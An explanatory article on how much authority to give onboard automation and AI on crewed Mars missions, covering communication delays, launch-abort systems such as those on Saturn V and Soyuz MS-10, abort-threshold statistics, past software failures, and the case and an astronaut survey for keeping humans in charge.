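# Delegating life-and-death decisions to AI on crewed missions to Mars and beyond

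## What a crew loses when Earth is far away

A life-and-death decision in spaceflight is a choice, or a failure to choose, that can by itself cause or prevent a crew member's death. Astronauts have so far shared most of these decisions with Mission Control, the team that monitors a flight from the ground, and have left a few to machines that react faster than people. A mission to Mars would disrupt this arrangement because radio messages would take minutes to arrive, nobody could evacuate the crew, and a handful of people would have to do work that now occupies dozens of specialists. Engineers and physicians therefore debate how much authority to give onboard machines, which range from systems that follow fixed rules to artificial intelligence (AI) that diagnoses illness or equipment faults.

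### Signal delay and blackout

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. NASA's *Mars Transportation* (2023) gives the nearest and farthest distances of the Moon and Mars. The estimates for Jupiter and Saturn are rougher, based on their distances from the Sun, about 5.2 and 9.5 times Earth's, and the 8.3 minutes sunlight takes to reach Earth.

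| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 360,000–405,000 km | 1.2–1.4 seconds | 2.4–2.7 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 54.6 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | about 630–930 million km | 35–52 minutes | 70–103 minutes |
| Saturn | about 1.3–1.6 billion km | 71–87 minutes | 2.4–2.9 hours |

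These are lower limits. For the coming Moon missions, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, expect a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds, because NASA's deep-space antenna network adds its own delays. For Mars, McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, studied four possible routes that leave Earth in 2039. They found one-way delays well above the three-minute figure, at 15 to 21 minutes during the stay at Mars, with a peak of 21 to 22 minutes between day 400 and day 500. People on the ground also need time to think. A timeline by Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, allows 20 minutes for the message to reach Earth, 15 to work on the problem and 20 for the reply,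 so the crew receives advice based on data almost an hour old.

For a few weeks of the mission, the crew would get no advice from Earth. About every 26 months, Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of the Sun, an alignment called solar conjunction. The Sun blocks signals between them, and the charged particles around it distort signals that pass close by. The length of the gap depends on how close to the Sun the radio band can be used. On average, Mars stays within 1 degree of the Sun in Earth's sky for about 3 days, within 2 degrees for about 12 and within 3 degrees for about 20. Using a limit of 2 degrees, McBrayer and colleagues found that every route they examined includes one long disruption. It lasts about 13 days if the crew makes a long stay at Mars, or 20 or 21 days on the way home if the stay is short.

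Robot operators wait out solar conjunction. *Communications with Curiosity during solar conjunction* describes how they load the rover's plans in advance and send it no commands for about two weeks. A crew has to go on living during that time. A relay spacecraft far ahead of Earth or behind it on the same orbit could pass signals around the Sun, but they would take roughly five minutes longer each way.

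### Three years without a way back

The orbits of Earth and Mars determine the length of the mission. The journey takes 6 to 12 months in each direction. On the route that needs the least energy, the crew waits 300 to 600 days at Mars until the planets line up for the return. A route that uses more energy cuts the stay to between 30 and 50 days. NASA's reference mission has a crew of at least four, two of whom go down to the surface for 30 days while the rest stay in orbit.

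A Mars mission would last about three years, with no resupply in transit, according to Vera (2025) in the NASA presentation *From Space to Street*. Three or four weeks after departure, getting home would already take about a year. The ship cannot simply turn round, and NASA's *Mars Mission Abort Considerations* (2023) assumes that it leaves with only enough propellant for the planned round trip. By contrast, the International Space Station (ISS) is about 400 kilometres up and had a medical evacuation as recently as January 2026, as Shelhamer (2026) notes in *Are we ready to send humans to Mars?*

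No crewed mission to Mars or beyond has a firm date. As of October 2026, NASA had not set one for a human landing on Mars, according to Standart's *Половин век обещават мисия до Марс!* (2026). Its crewed flights are for now focused on the Moon, with a docking test in Earth orbit planned for 2027 and a landing for 2028 (NASA, 2026). The agency also plans to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, to Mars with helicopters but no people. It is due to launch in late 2028 at the earliest, as Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026) reports.

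SpaceX has made more progress on a vehicle than on a mission. Its Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, and on 14 November the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). In May the company announced a two-year crewed flight past Mars but gave no date (Wicho, *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada de un Starship*, 2026). In July its chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke of people leaving for Mars in five to seven years (Jin, *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*, 2026). That looks optimistic, because Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete Moon or Mars missions (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

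### What Mission Control does now

According to Parisi and colleagues, the ISS ground team relies on real-time contact to command the vehicle, solve safety-critical problems and guide the crew through complex operations. More than 80 specialists do this work at any moment. Buckland and colleagues put their combined console experience at about 660 years across 22 disciplines, compared with about 91 years of relevant work experience for a typical crew of four. The gap is larger than these totals suggest, because each controller knows one system in depth and uses that knowledge daily, whereas an astronaut trains on everything from electrical power to medicine and may need a skill long after the last lesson.

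Two Apollo missions show how the ground can help a crew in real time. At the end of a moonwalk on Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his companion to secure them before they snagged. The stakes were much higher on Apollo 13, when the crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. Controllers believed that a failing fuel cell in the main ship had 18 minutes left, but the normal procedure for transferring the navigation data took about 20 minutes. They shortened it on the spot and read the new steps to the crew while answering questions from three astronauts. Parisi and colleagues think even a lunar delay of 5 to 14 seconds might have made this exchange unworkable. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, the power would have run out before Earth received the first call.

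Parisi and colleagues used such incidents to work out which tasks must move aboard as the round-trip delay grows. With almost no delay, ground control keeps nearly full command. At about 3 seconds, as on Apollo, the crew has to do the piloting. Between 5 and 10 seconds, the ground can no longer oversee the crew's work well enough to stop a mistake, and at one to five minutes the crew must make some time-critical decisions alone. At around 10 minutes, the ground can no longer manage the vehicle continuously, and all the immediate work passes to the crew. At 40 minutes, the ground can still help with planning and analysis. Parisi and colleagues rightly call these thresholds notional, because no crew has ever flown with a delay of more than about three seconds. The thresholds for longer delays are inferred from flights that had help from the ground.

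Work transferred from the ground also takes up the crew's time. A NASA staffing model of a nine-month transit to Mars predicted that, with ground tasks moved to the crew, the ship would need more than six people to do as much as four do on the ISS. NASA's formal list of health and performance risks includes the possibility that a crew without today's ground support cannot respond adequately to critical malfunctions that nobody anticipated, according to NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*.

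### How often something urgent goes wrong

An anomaly is any unexpected behaviour of the spacecraft, whether or not anyone knows its cause. Buckland and colleagues counted 362 anomalies in the reports on the eleven crewed Apollo flights. Of these, 35 needed urgent diagnosis, about three per flight. On the ISS, vehicle incidents that need urgent diagnosis have averaged 1.7 a year.

At the ISS rate, a three-year mission would have an average of 1.7 × 3 = 5.1 urgent incidents. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−5.1), or about 99.4 per cent, and the chance of at least three is about 88 per cent. By the same calculation, the chance that an urgent incident begins during a three-week blackout is about 9 per cent.

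The ISS average, though, could be too low or too high for a Mars ship. Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrated Human Health Risk Assessment* that the station had a higher rate when it was new, with three to four incidents a year during its first six years. The first Mars ship would be new for its whole voyage, and at that rate it would have 9 to 12 incidents in three years. But the ISS is a very large laboratory, and a smaller ship with fewer parts might fail less often. Apollo's rate would give more than 300 urgent problems over three years. That figure is of little use for planning because the Apollo flights packed launches, dockings and landings into a few days.

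Maintenance differs too, because the ISS receives spare parts regularly and can send failed units back to Earth, while a Mars crew has only what it packed. Valinia and colleagues expect spares to dwindle and training to fade during the voyage, although the crew's knowledge of its ship should improve. The ISS count also leaves out illness. Most importantly, it records how often urgent problems arose when Mission Control was available to help, not how often four people could have solved them alone.

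### Time-to-effect

Whether Earth can help with a given problem depends on its time-to-effect, the time between the start of a fault or illness and irreversible harm. Vera lists it first among the things that flight controllers weigh, ahead of the next worst outcome, a possible common cause and the cues that would confirm a diagnosis. Call the time-to-effect T, the one-way delay d, the time the ground needs to find an answer w, and the time the crew needs to carry it out a. Earth can save the situation only if

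T > 2d + w + a.

In Buckland's timeline, the one-way delay d is 20 minutes and the work w takes 15, so 2d + w is 55 minutes. If the time available, T, is shorter than that, the crew or a machine aboard has to make the decision. If T is also too short for a person to notice the problem, understand it and act, only a machine can respond in time.

### Levels of delegation

Machines aboard can hold very different amounts of authority, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

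- The machine advises. Shelhamer describes learned software that would detect anomalies, alert the crew and, if possible, suggest a diagnosis. The crew does the rest.
- The machine acts after approval. The Apollo guidance computer prepared an engine burn by itself, but asked for consent a few seconds before ignition and waited for an astronaut to press a key.
- The machine acts unless vetoed. Russia's Soyuz capsule normally docks automatically, and its commander can take over by hand.
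- The machine acts with no veto possible. An uncrewed case comes from Starship's November flight, on which the booster's guidance system triggered an automated abort and diverted it to an offshore landing point, according to Rediff's *SpaceX makes history, catches Starship returning from orbit* (2026). Nobody was aboard to countermand it.

The boundaries between levels of AI autonomy shift with how quickly an action takes effect. A crew with only two seconds to veto an action has little real chance to stop it, and a machine that needs approval from Earth cannot act at all during a communications blackout.

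The level of delegation does not indicate which technology is used. A fixed rule may have full authority over a valve while a far more capable learned model only advises. Automation means that a machine carries out a function instead of a person, and it may follow fixed rules or a learned model. With fixed rules, engineers write down the condition and the response beforehand. In the ISS cooling-loop failure of 2013, for instance, a pump shut itself off on a low-temperature warning. Most fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software works this way, noticing a foreseen fault, locating it and running a prepared response. Reviewers can read the rules and test them one by one, but the rules cover only what somebody foresaw, and Vera remarks that today's response procedures are "one failure deep". A learned model takes its behaviour from training data. It may cope with combinations that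 no engineer listed, but for the same reason nobody can tell in advance how it will respond to each one.

In NASA's human-rating rules, which a spacecraft must satisfy before it carries people, "autonomous" means able to operate without help from Earth. Buckland and colleagues use the word this way when they write of "4 autonomous crewmembers". An astronaut who repairs a pump by hand during a communications blackout is autonomous without any automation, while a thruster that fires on a computer's command from Houston is automated but depends entirely on Earth. "Earth independence" is a less ambiguous term for what NASA means.

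### The decisions at stake

Seven kinds of decision matter most for the question of delegation. The times in the table are orders of magnitude.

| Decision | What someone or something must settle | Usual time-to-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Whether to break off a launch, docking or descent | Seconds to minutes |
| Landing | How to steer, and where to touch down | Seconds to minutes |
| Life-support response | What to isolate, shut down or restart when air, cooling or power fails | Minutes to days |
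| Medical treatment | Which diagnosis to act on, and with which drug or procedure | Minutes to weeks |
| Spacewalk recall | Whether to order astronauts outside back to the airlock | Minutes to hours |
| Triage | Who receives scarce care, oxygen or medicine first | Minutes to months |
| Changes to the mission | Whether to skip a landing, shorten a stay or alter the route | Days to months |

Several rows cover emergencies that give the crew very different amounts of time to respond. A large hole in the hull and a slow leak both call for a life-support response, but the hole leaves the crew minutes and the leak leaves days, so one level of delegation may not suit a whole row.

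## The view that machines should act when people cannot react in time

When a rocket starts to break up, the failure can harm the crew in a few seconds or less, often before a person can respond. Many spacecraft engineers conclude that only an automatic response, tested before the flight, can protect the crew in such a case. On this view, people still make the choice, but years in advance, when designers decide what the machine measures, how bad a reading must be to trigger a response, and what the machine does next.

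NASA's work on Earth independence applies the same reasoning to a whole mission. Vera, a senior scientist at the agency's Ames Research Center, wants onboard systems to "automate as much as safely possible" and to work with the crew and the ground on the rest. In his scheme for Mars, fault detection, isolation, and recovery (FDIR) software responds first, the crew handles what it cannot solve, and Earth manages everything that is not urgent.

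Launch engineers have long let the time available determine whether a machine or the crew decides to abort. *Evolution of Abort Management of Crewed Launch Vehicles* (Herbella, Mingee and Heinsheimer, 2011) describes how the designers of the Gemini-Titan rocket in the 1960s listed its possible failures and chose between an automatic abort and a crew decision according to how quickly each failure required a response. *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis* (Hanson, Hill and Beard) makes a similar division for Ares I, a crew rocket that NASA later cancelled. It assumes an automated decision when the rocket loses control, whereas the crew can wait and abort later if the rocket is flying steadily but will not reach orbit. The argument therefore requires only that the machine be fast and right often enough, even if its judgement is no better than a person's.

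### From sensor to escape motor

A launch abort pulls the crew capsule off a failing rocket. The emergency detection system on the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon, worked in four steps.

1. Sensors measured the rocket's behaviour. Gyroscopes tracked how fast it was turning, and pressure switches showed whether each engine was producing thrust.
2. Redundant channels voted. The system had three sensors for each critical quantity and acted when two of the three agreed, so one broken sensor could neither start an abort nor prevent one.
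3. The system compared the result with a fixed threshold.
4. If the reading crossed the threshold, the system shut down the engines, fired the charges that separated the spacecraft and ignited the escape motors.

NASA's flight manual for the Saturn V that launched Apollo 8 lists three conditions for an automatic abort: a structural break between the rocket's instrument unit and the spacecraft, a drop below 90 per cent of rated thrust in two or more first-stage engines, and a turn faster than 4 degrees per second in pitch or yaw, or 20 degrees per second in roll. The two-engine rule did not apply in the first 30 seconds, and the automatic mode ended about 100 seconds after liftoff, as NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem* also notes.

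The astronauts could switch off the engine and turning-rate triggers separately, and the commander could start an abort by twisting a handle anticlockwise. For most manual aborts, the crew was to wait for two independent signs of trouble, such as a warning light and a call from the ground. But the manual warned that in a large share of time-critical failures, particularly at liftoff and staging, the pilot would have to act before the abort light or the call came. Apollo's designers automated aborts for only some of the fast failures and relied on quick pilots for the rest.

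The Soyuz MS-10 launch of 11 October 2018 is a clearer case of a machine acting before people could. The rocket carried the cosmonaut Aleksei Ovchinin and the NASA astronaut Nick Hague. About two minutes into the flight, its four side boosters should have dropped away. A sensor on each booster opens a valve, and the escaping gas pushes the top of the booster clear. Workers had bent one sensor by about 6 degrees during assembly, according to ESA's *The type of sensor that caused the malfunction during launch* (2018). The valve on that booster stayed shut, and the booster slid down and struck the central stage, which lost pressure and swung off course.

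*Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (Bergin, 2018) and *Soyuz MS-10 makes emergency landing after a launch failure* (Zak) give the most detailed timings. Bergin relied partly on unnamed sources.

| Time after liftoff | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 114.6 s | The rocket drops its main escape tower, as planned | Zak |
| 117.80 s | The side boosters begin to separate | Bergin |
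| 118–119 s | One booster fails to clear the central stage | Bergin |
| 121.57 s | The capsule's computer commands an abort | Bergin |
| 121.62 s | Motors pull the capsule's section free | Bergin |
| 160 s | The descent capsule separates and begins to fall | Zak |
| 165 s | Ground control radios that a booster has failed | Zak |

The abort command came when the rocket had tipped more than seven degrees off course. Because the escape tower had already separated, the system used four solid-fuel motors on the protective shroud around the spacecraft. One pair fired immediately and the other 0.32 seconds later. The capsule coasted to a height of 93 kilometres and landed just under 20 minutes after liftoff, with both men unhurt.

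These timings are not fully consistent. Zak describes a six-second pause after booster separation, during which the abort logic waits for the central stage to stabilize. If that pause began at 117.80 seconds, it would have ended at 123.8 seconds, two seconds after the abort in Bergin's account. A Russian deputy prime minister put the abort at 123 seconds. One of the figures may be wrong, or the pause may start earlier.

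The crew had no time to decide whether to abort. Hague told SpaceNews that the booster-failure light came on only after the abort system had pulled the capsule away. In an interview reported by TASS, he said the first thing he really noticed was being shaken from side to side. The ground's message arrived about 43 seconds after the abort, even though the rocket was only a few hundred kilometres away, where radio delay is negligible.

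### False aborts and missed aborts

An abort system can miss a real failure or take a crew off a healthy rocket. Lo, Johnson and Breckenridge describe in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection* how engineers on NASA's Space Launch System weighed the risk of both errors for each proposed abort trigger.

Voting among sensors reduces the risk of a false abort caused by broken sensors. A NASA analysis uses a hypothetical sensor that fails once in 100,000 uses. In 15 per cent of those failures it reads high, which signals an abort, and in the rest it reads low. With three such sensors, if any one high reading triggers an abort, the chance of a false abort is about 4.5 in a million. Requiring two of the three to agree lowers that chance to about 7 in a trillion, but raises the chance that broken sensors hide a real failure from less than one in a quadrillion to about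 2 in 10 billion. This trade-off is very favourable as long as the sensors fail independently, but voting does not help if the same assembly mistake damages all three.

Thresholds are harder to set, because even a healthy rocket sways in gusty wind. Hanson and colleagues simulated thousands of healthy flights with varied winds, engines and launch dates, and looked for an abort limit that a healthy rocket would cross very rarely, such as once in a million flights. They first set the limit by assuming that the readings followed a normal distribution. When they reran the simulation with new random numbers, healthy rockets crossed the limit far more often than intended, because extreme readings were much more common than a normal distribution predicts.

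They then modelled only the most extreme 5 per cent of readings. In the simplest version of their method, the threshold x* is

x* = μ + σ ln(1/p*),

where μ is the reading at which the extreme tail begins, σ measures how far the tail stretches, and p* is the allowed probability of a false alarm in one slice of the ascent. If the readings stay correlated over 2,000 feet and the ascent covers 200,000 feet, there are 100 slices, so a one-in-a-million target for the flight allows only one in 100 million per slice. Under this formula, making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by about 2.3σ. A rocket that really is failing then has to swing further before the system reacts, and the crew loses part of the time it needs to get away.

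Suppose, using invented numbers, that each launch carries four astronauts and that one launch in 100 fails in a way that kills everyone still aboard. Each astronaut has a 5 per cent chance of dying in an abort. A sensitive threshold for aborting misses 2 per cent of failures and aborts 5 per cent of healthy flights, while a tolerant one misses 10 per cent of failures and aborts 0.1 per cent of healthy flights.

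| Expected deaths in 10,000 launches (invented numbers) | Sensitive threshold | Tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the system misses | 8 | 40 |
| Justified aborts | 20 | 18 |
| False aborts | 99 | 2 |
| Total | 127 | 60 |

The tolerant threshold misses five times as many failures as the sensitive one but leads to fewer than half as many deaths. If half of all launches failed, the sensitive threshold would lead to fewer deaths, about 1,430 compared with 2,900. The number of deaths is the same for both when about 3 per cent of launches fail.

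Abort-system designers have much more reason to worry about false aborts when a rocket rarely fails. When John Glenn flew on a Mercury-Atlas in 1962, the rocket's success rate was 50 per cent, according to Herbella and colleagues. By 2011, the Atlas family had flown more than 110 times since its last failure that would have immediately endangered a crew. Designers worried about false aborts in both periods.

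The danger of the abort matters just as much. If staying on a failing rocket is always fatal and staying on a healthy one is safe, the crew should leave once the chance that the rocket is failing exceeds the chance of dying in the abort. Near Earth, rescue teams can reach a capsule within hours. An abort during a descent to Mars would have to take the crew back up to orbit or land them somewhere with no help. If such an abort killed half the people who tried it, the break-even failure rate in the example would rise from 3 per cent to 38 per cent. An abort threshold that is sensible for a Florida launch could therefore be dangerously low at Mars.

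### Software that may destroy a crewed rocket

A flight termination system protects people on the ground, while a launch abort system protects the crew. If a rocket strays towards a populated area, explosive charges rupture its tanks and its engines stop, as NASA explains in a bulletin on adapting these systems for crewed flight. For decades, an officer on the ground watched the rocket's path and sent the command. A Falcon 9 launch on 19 February 2017 was the first to use onboard software for this job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*.

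An autonomous flight termination system compares the rocket's measured flight with rules that people wrote before launch, and destroys the rocket if it breaks them. Designers of uncrewed rockets worry more that the charges will fail to fire than that they will fire by mistake. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that this priority shapes the design down to small units of code. Many kinds of unrecoverable software error are each enough to destroy the rocket. That may be reasonable when the rocket is carrying a satellite.

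With people aboard, NASA requires that no single fault can destroy the vehicle. Engineers must also consider a delay between the decision and the explosion so that the crew can escape, and decide what people should be able to see, command or override during the launch. The arming switch also needs rethinking. NASA (2023) notes that the Space Force, which runs the launch ranges, allows the switch to sit in ground equipment and drop out of use once the ground crew has left, but the astronauts are still aboard then.

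Mercury-Atlas rockets carried a timer that delayed the explosion for three seconds after a destruct command. The delay worked on an uncrewed test in April 1961, when the rocket failed and safety officers ordered its destruction. The abort system detected the order and pulled the capsule away, and engineers recovered the capsule undamaged.

Flight termination is also the clearest case of designers deciding in advance who bears a risk. It matters for a Mars mission only while the crew is leaving Earth, because a ship far from Earth doesn't endanger people on the ground.

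### Leaks, fires and landings

After launch, fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software provides most of the fast protection. It checks readings against limits or a model of normal behaviour, and usually responds to a fault by switching to a backup or putting the system into a safe state.

A pressure leak shows how software can estimate the time-to-effect for itself. Through a hole of fixed size, air escapes roughly in proportion to the pressure left in the cabin. If the pressure is p and is falling at a rate r, the time until it reaches the lowest safe value, p_min, is about

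T = (p/r) ln(p/p_min).

If a cabin at normal sea-level pressure, 101 kilopascals, initially loses one kilopascal a minute, the crew has about 45 minutes before it reaches a lower limit of 65. At an initial loss of ten kilopascals a minute, they have four and a half. Advice from Earth would come too late in both cases for a crew at Mars's usual distance, since a reply takes 55 minutes to arrive in Buckland and colleagues' timeline. On the ISS, the software sounds the alarm, closes valves that vent air into space and stops the fans that move air between modules, but the crew still has to find the leak and shut the right hatch.

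Fire calls for a similar split between software and crew. In weightlessness hot air does not rise, so a flame depends heavily on fans for fresh oxygen. When a smoke detector trips, the software can stop the ventilation at once, and the crew then looks for the source, cuts its power and uses an extinguisher if needed. Dust sometimes sets off smoke detectors, but a few minutes without fans does little harm, so designers can set a sensitive threshold. That threshold would be too dangerous for a system that automatically emptied a module of air to smother the flames, because somebody might be inside.

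Alarm counts from the ISS suggest how much this distinction matters. Vera reports an average of 29 alarms a year that call for immediate action by the crew or ground control to prevent injury, death or damage. That is about 17 alarms for each vehicle incident that needed urgent diagnosis. A ship that responded to every alarm with a drastic, irreversible action would soon harm its crew.

If a spacecraft starts to tumble, its solar panels and antenna swing away from the Sun and Earth, and it may lose power and radio contact. Software can detect the spin from gyroscopes, shut the valves of a thruster that is stuck open and steady the ship with backup thrusters. If that fails, a robotic probe usually enters a safe mode, in which it points its panels at the Sun, turns off nonessential systems and waits for instructions. A crewed ship cannot always stop and wait during an engine burn, and it can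 never do so during a landing.

A Mars landing has to be controlled from aboard the vehicle. Robotic landers take about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. Even when Mars is nearest to Earth, a signal takes six minutes to make the round trip, which leaves about a minute for someone on Earth to find a solution and for the lander to carry it out. At the longer delays that McBrayer and colleagues expect during a stay at Mars, the vehicle would have landed or crashed before Earth learned that it had entered the atmosphere.

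During a landing, a computer has to time the braking and adjust the engines many times a second, but a person might still choose where to land. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was steering towards a field of boulders and flew on to smoother ground. In 2021, NASA's Perseverance rover chose its own landing spot by matching camera images to a stored map and selecting a safe place within reach. A crew that has been weightless for months may be in poor condition to fly a landing as Armstrong did, which strengthens the case for letting the machine fly and giving the crew a say in where it lands.

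### A precedent from fighter aircraft

The nearest precedent on Earth is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

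The system's designers ranked preventing a crash third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who had seen the danger would already have acted. Waiting keeps false alarms rare, which matters because pilots tend to disable equipment that interrupts them. The pilot can also override a recovery or switch the system off.

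By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student blacked out in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system began to pull up while his instructor was still radioing him to recover. Flight recorders preserve such events, so investigators can check whether the aircraft would have hit the ground.

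The fighter's system is probably the best evidence that people whose lives depend on a machine will let it take the controls, but this evidence applies only partly to a Mars ship. The system guards against one well-understood danger, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. It also improved over many flights in aircraft that take off every day, whereas a Mars lander might carry people once every two years.

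### Bad sensors, wrong clocks and unlisted faults

Critics of the view point out that all these systems act only on what somebody foresaw. *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* (2015), on the Atlas V, calls trying to understand all of a rocket's failures and their combinations "a daunting and seemingly endless task". Even a prepared response that otherwise works well can do harm when its inputs are wrong.

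Boeing's Starliner capsule showed this in December 2019, on its first orbital flight, which was uncrewed. Before launch, the capsule took its mission time from the Atlas V rocket at the wrong point, which set its clock off by about 11 hours. After separation, the software followed the wrong part of the flight plan, so it did not fire the engines for orbit on time and used a great deal of propellant keeping the capsule precisely pointed. Controllers had trouble radioing corrective commands to the capsule. It landed safely two days later. Space Today's *SpaceX aces Crew Dragon launch abort test, destroys rocket on purpose* notes that the clock error kept Starliner from reaching the space station.

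A bad sensor reading during a landing can be fatal within seconds. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars under its parachute when its rotation sensor briefly hit the top of its range. The software used that reading to calculate an altitude below ground level, so it released the parachute, fired the braking engines for a few seconds and switched to its routine for operating on the surface. The lander was still more than three kilometres up, and it crashed. No message from Earth could have arrived in time, and a passenger would have had only moments to notice that the altitude was impossible.

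Gemini VI is a counterexample. On 12 December 1965 its engines ignited, but a plug at the base of the rocket had dropped out too early and started a timer that should have started at liftoff. The detection system registered no upward movement and shut the engines down. Nobody could be sure whether the rocket was stable on the pad or had been released, and the rules called for the crew to eject. Wally Schirra had felt no motion and decided not to. The rocket remained stable, and he and Tom Stafford launched three days later. An automatic system following the same rule would have ejected both men from a safe spacecraft.

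An abort trigger does not need to identify the cause of a fault, which gives engineers who favour automation a good reply to the charge that it covers only foreseen faults. Hanson and colleagues recommend watching for motion beyond anything a healthy rocket would show, and leaving the diagnosis until after the flight. On MS-10, the seven-degree limit was enough without a rule about a bent sensor, and it would have caught many other faults too.

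The reply works because the only good response to a failing rocket is to leave it. A crew on its way to Mars has nowhere to go, so the response has to suit the particular fault, and the software needs much more information before it acts. The argument is therefore far weaker for unforeseen faults in deep space than for launch.

Engineers guard against faulty sensors and clocks with independent checks. The emergency detection system that Herbella and colleagues describe for the Atlas V has two separate processors, either of which can detect a failure. It acts only when enough sensor readings stay outside their limits for long enough, and several safeguards must clear before it can send an abort signal. Runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor limits a more complex controller, follows the same principle. Such checks could have caught the error in Starliner's clock, since an 11-hour disagreement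 with any second source of time would have been obvious.

On Starliner, there was also time for a person to help. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said that astronauts, had any been aboard, could have taken over and might have reached the station. That supports letting a crew override errors that unfold over minutes, which NASA's human-rating rules generally call for anyway. It is weak evidence that a crew should have to approve an abort that must happen within two seconds. When there is so little time, the realistic alternative to an imperfect machine is no protection at all, so the case for automatic action is strong.

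The main weakness of this view for Mars missions is the shortage of flights. Hanson and colleagues warn that the system may abort a healthy flight if the models used to set its thresholds are wrong, and they want test flights to check those models before a crew depends on them. Soyuz's limits were based on decades of launches, but the first crewed Mars lander will have at most a few uncrewed landings of the same design. Its builders will therefore know much less about what a healthy descent looks like and how far a reading can vary before it indicates a real fault.

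## The view that people should keep the decision

The case for human authority also starts from the shortage of test flights. If nobody can predict all the ways a Mars ship might fail, someone aboard has to deal with the unexpected failures. People who hold this view want the crew to decide urgent matters and Earth to decide whatever can wait for a reply. Machines would monitor the instruments, sort the information and advise.

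An astronaut can smell burning insulation, feel an unfamiliar vibration or see that a crewmate is confused, even if the ship has no sensors for these things. People can also use equipment in ways its designers never intended. On Apollo 13, the crew followed instructions from engineers on the ground and used a hose, plastic bags and tape to make the main ship's square carbon dioxide filters work in the lunar module.

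The rest of the argument is moral. The crew members' lives depend on the decision, which gives them a strong reason to take care and arguably a right to make the final choice. An astronaut can also explain a choice afterwards and, unlike a computer, be held accountable for it.

In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues describe human intervention as often the last resort when a critical system fails unexpectedly. They expect machines to help the crew monitor data, recognise patterns and find information, but write that "human innovation will not be replaced by machines". Their co-author Vera has a scheme for Mars that also leaves people to handle the faults software cannot solve.

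A machine might also choose badly even with perfect data. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, imagines software that avoids space debris by taking a course that adds several months to the journey. Anderson proposes that the software present several options with their risks and let the crew choose. This works because a crew usually has time to consider a choice that will affect it for months. Anderson also wants human oversight of launch and landing decisions, but the argument is much weaker there because some aborts must happen within two seconds.

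Wang argues in *Space AI* (2025) that communication delays and time-critical decisions make purely manual control inadequate. Most defenders of human authority would agree. They are mainly concerned with who makes the final decision when a person has enough time to make it.

### A survey of astronauts

Anderson put the question to people whom the answer could affect. The survey went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of these, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it between 11 June and 29 July 2025. Seventeen of the 27 had been analog astronauts and eight had flown in space.

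None of them wanted AI to make decisions with full autonomy. Sixteen favoured collaboration between people and AI, and 14 favoured people making the decisions with AI as a tool, so some evidently chose both. Anderson then described four situations: running the life-support system, making routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while the backup worked, and responding to a micrometeorite hole in the hull. Across the four, the most popular role for AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision.

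Respondents became more demanding as the danger rose. In one situation, 92 per cent wanted the AI to be free of error at least 99 per cent of the time. Up to 84 per cent wanted it to explain its decisions fully, and nearly all wanted an override that always worked. Most would accept only a minimal risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergency response, but more of them would accept a moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments.

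The sample is small, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Anderson puts the margin of error at about 17.6 percentage points. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample of the 123 and none supported full autonomy, the whole group could still include about 11 supporters, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The survey also asks what crews would accept, which may differ from what would keep them alive.

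The written comments show more disagreement than the totals. One respondent compared current AI to a crewmate who lies confidently and would be dropped from the flight early in training. Another would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. A third thought the acceptable risk should depend on whether the AI could injure someone before a person could step in. This is close to the time-to-effect argument for automatic aborts.

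### Gemini VI, Apollo 11 and Starliner

Wally Schirra's refusal to eject from Gemini VI when its engines shut down on the pad looks like a clear success for human judgement. The engines had run for only 1.2 seconds, according to NASA. The rules called for ejection because the mission clock had started, according to Spaceflight Histories. If the rocket had risen even slightly and fallen back, staying could have killed Schirra and his crewmate, Tom Stafford. But ejecting was dangerous too. The cabin had been full of pure oxygen for over an hour, and Stafford later said the seats' rockets would probably have set both men alight.

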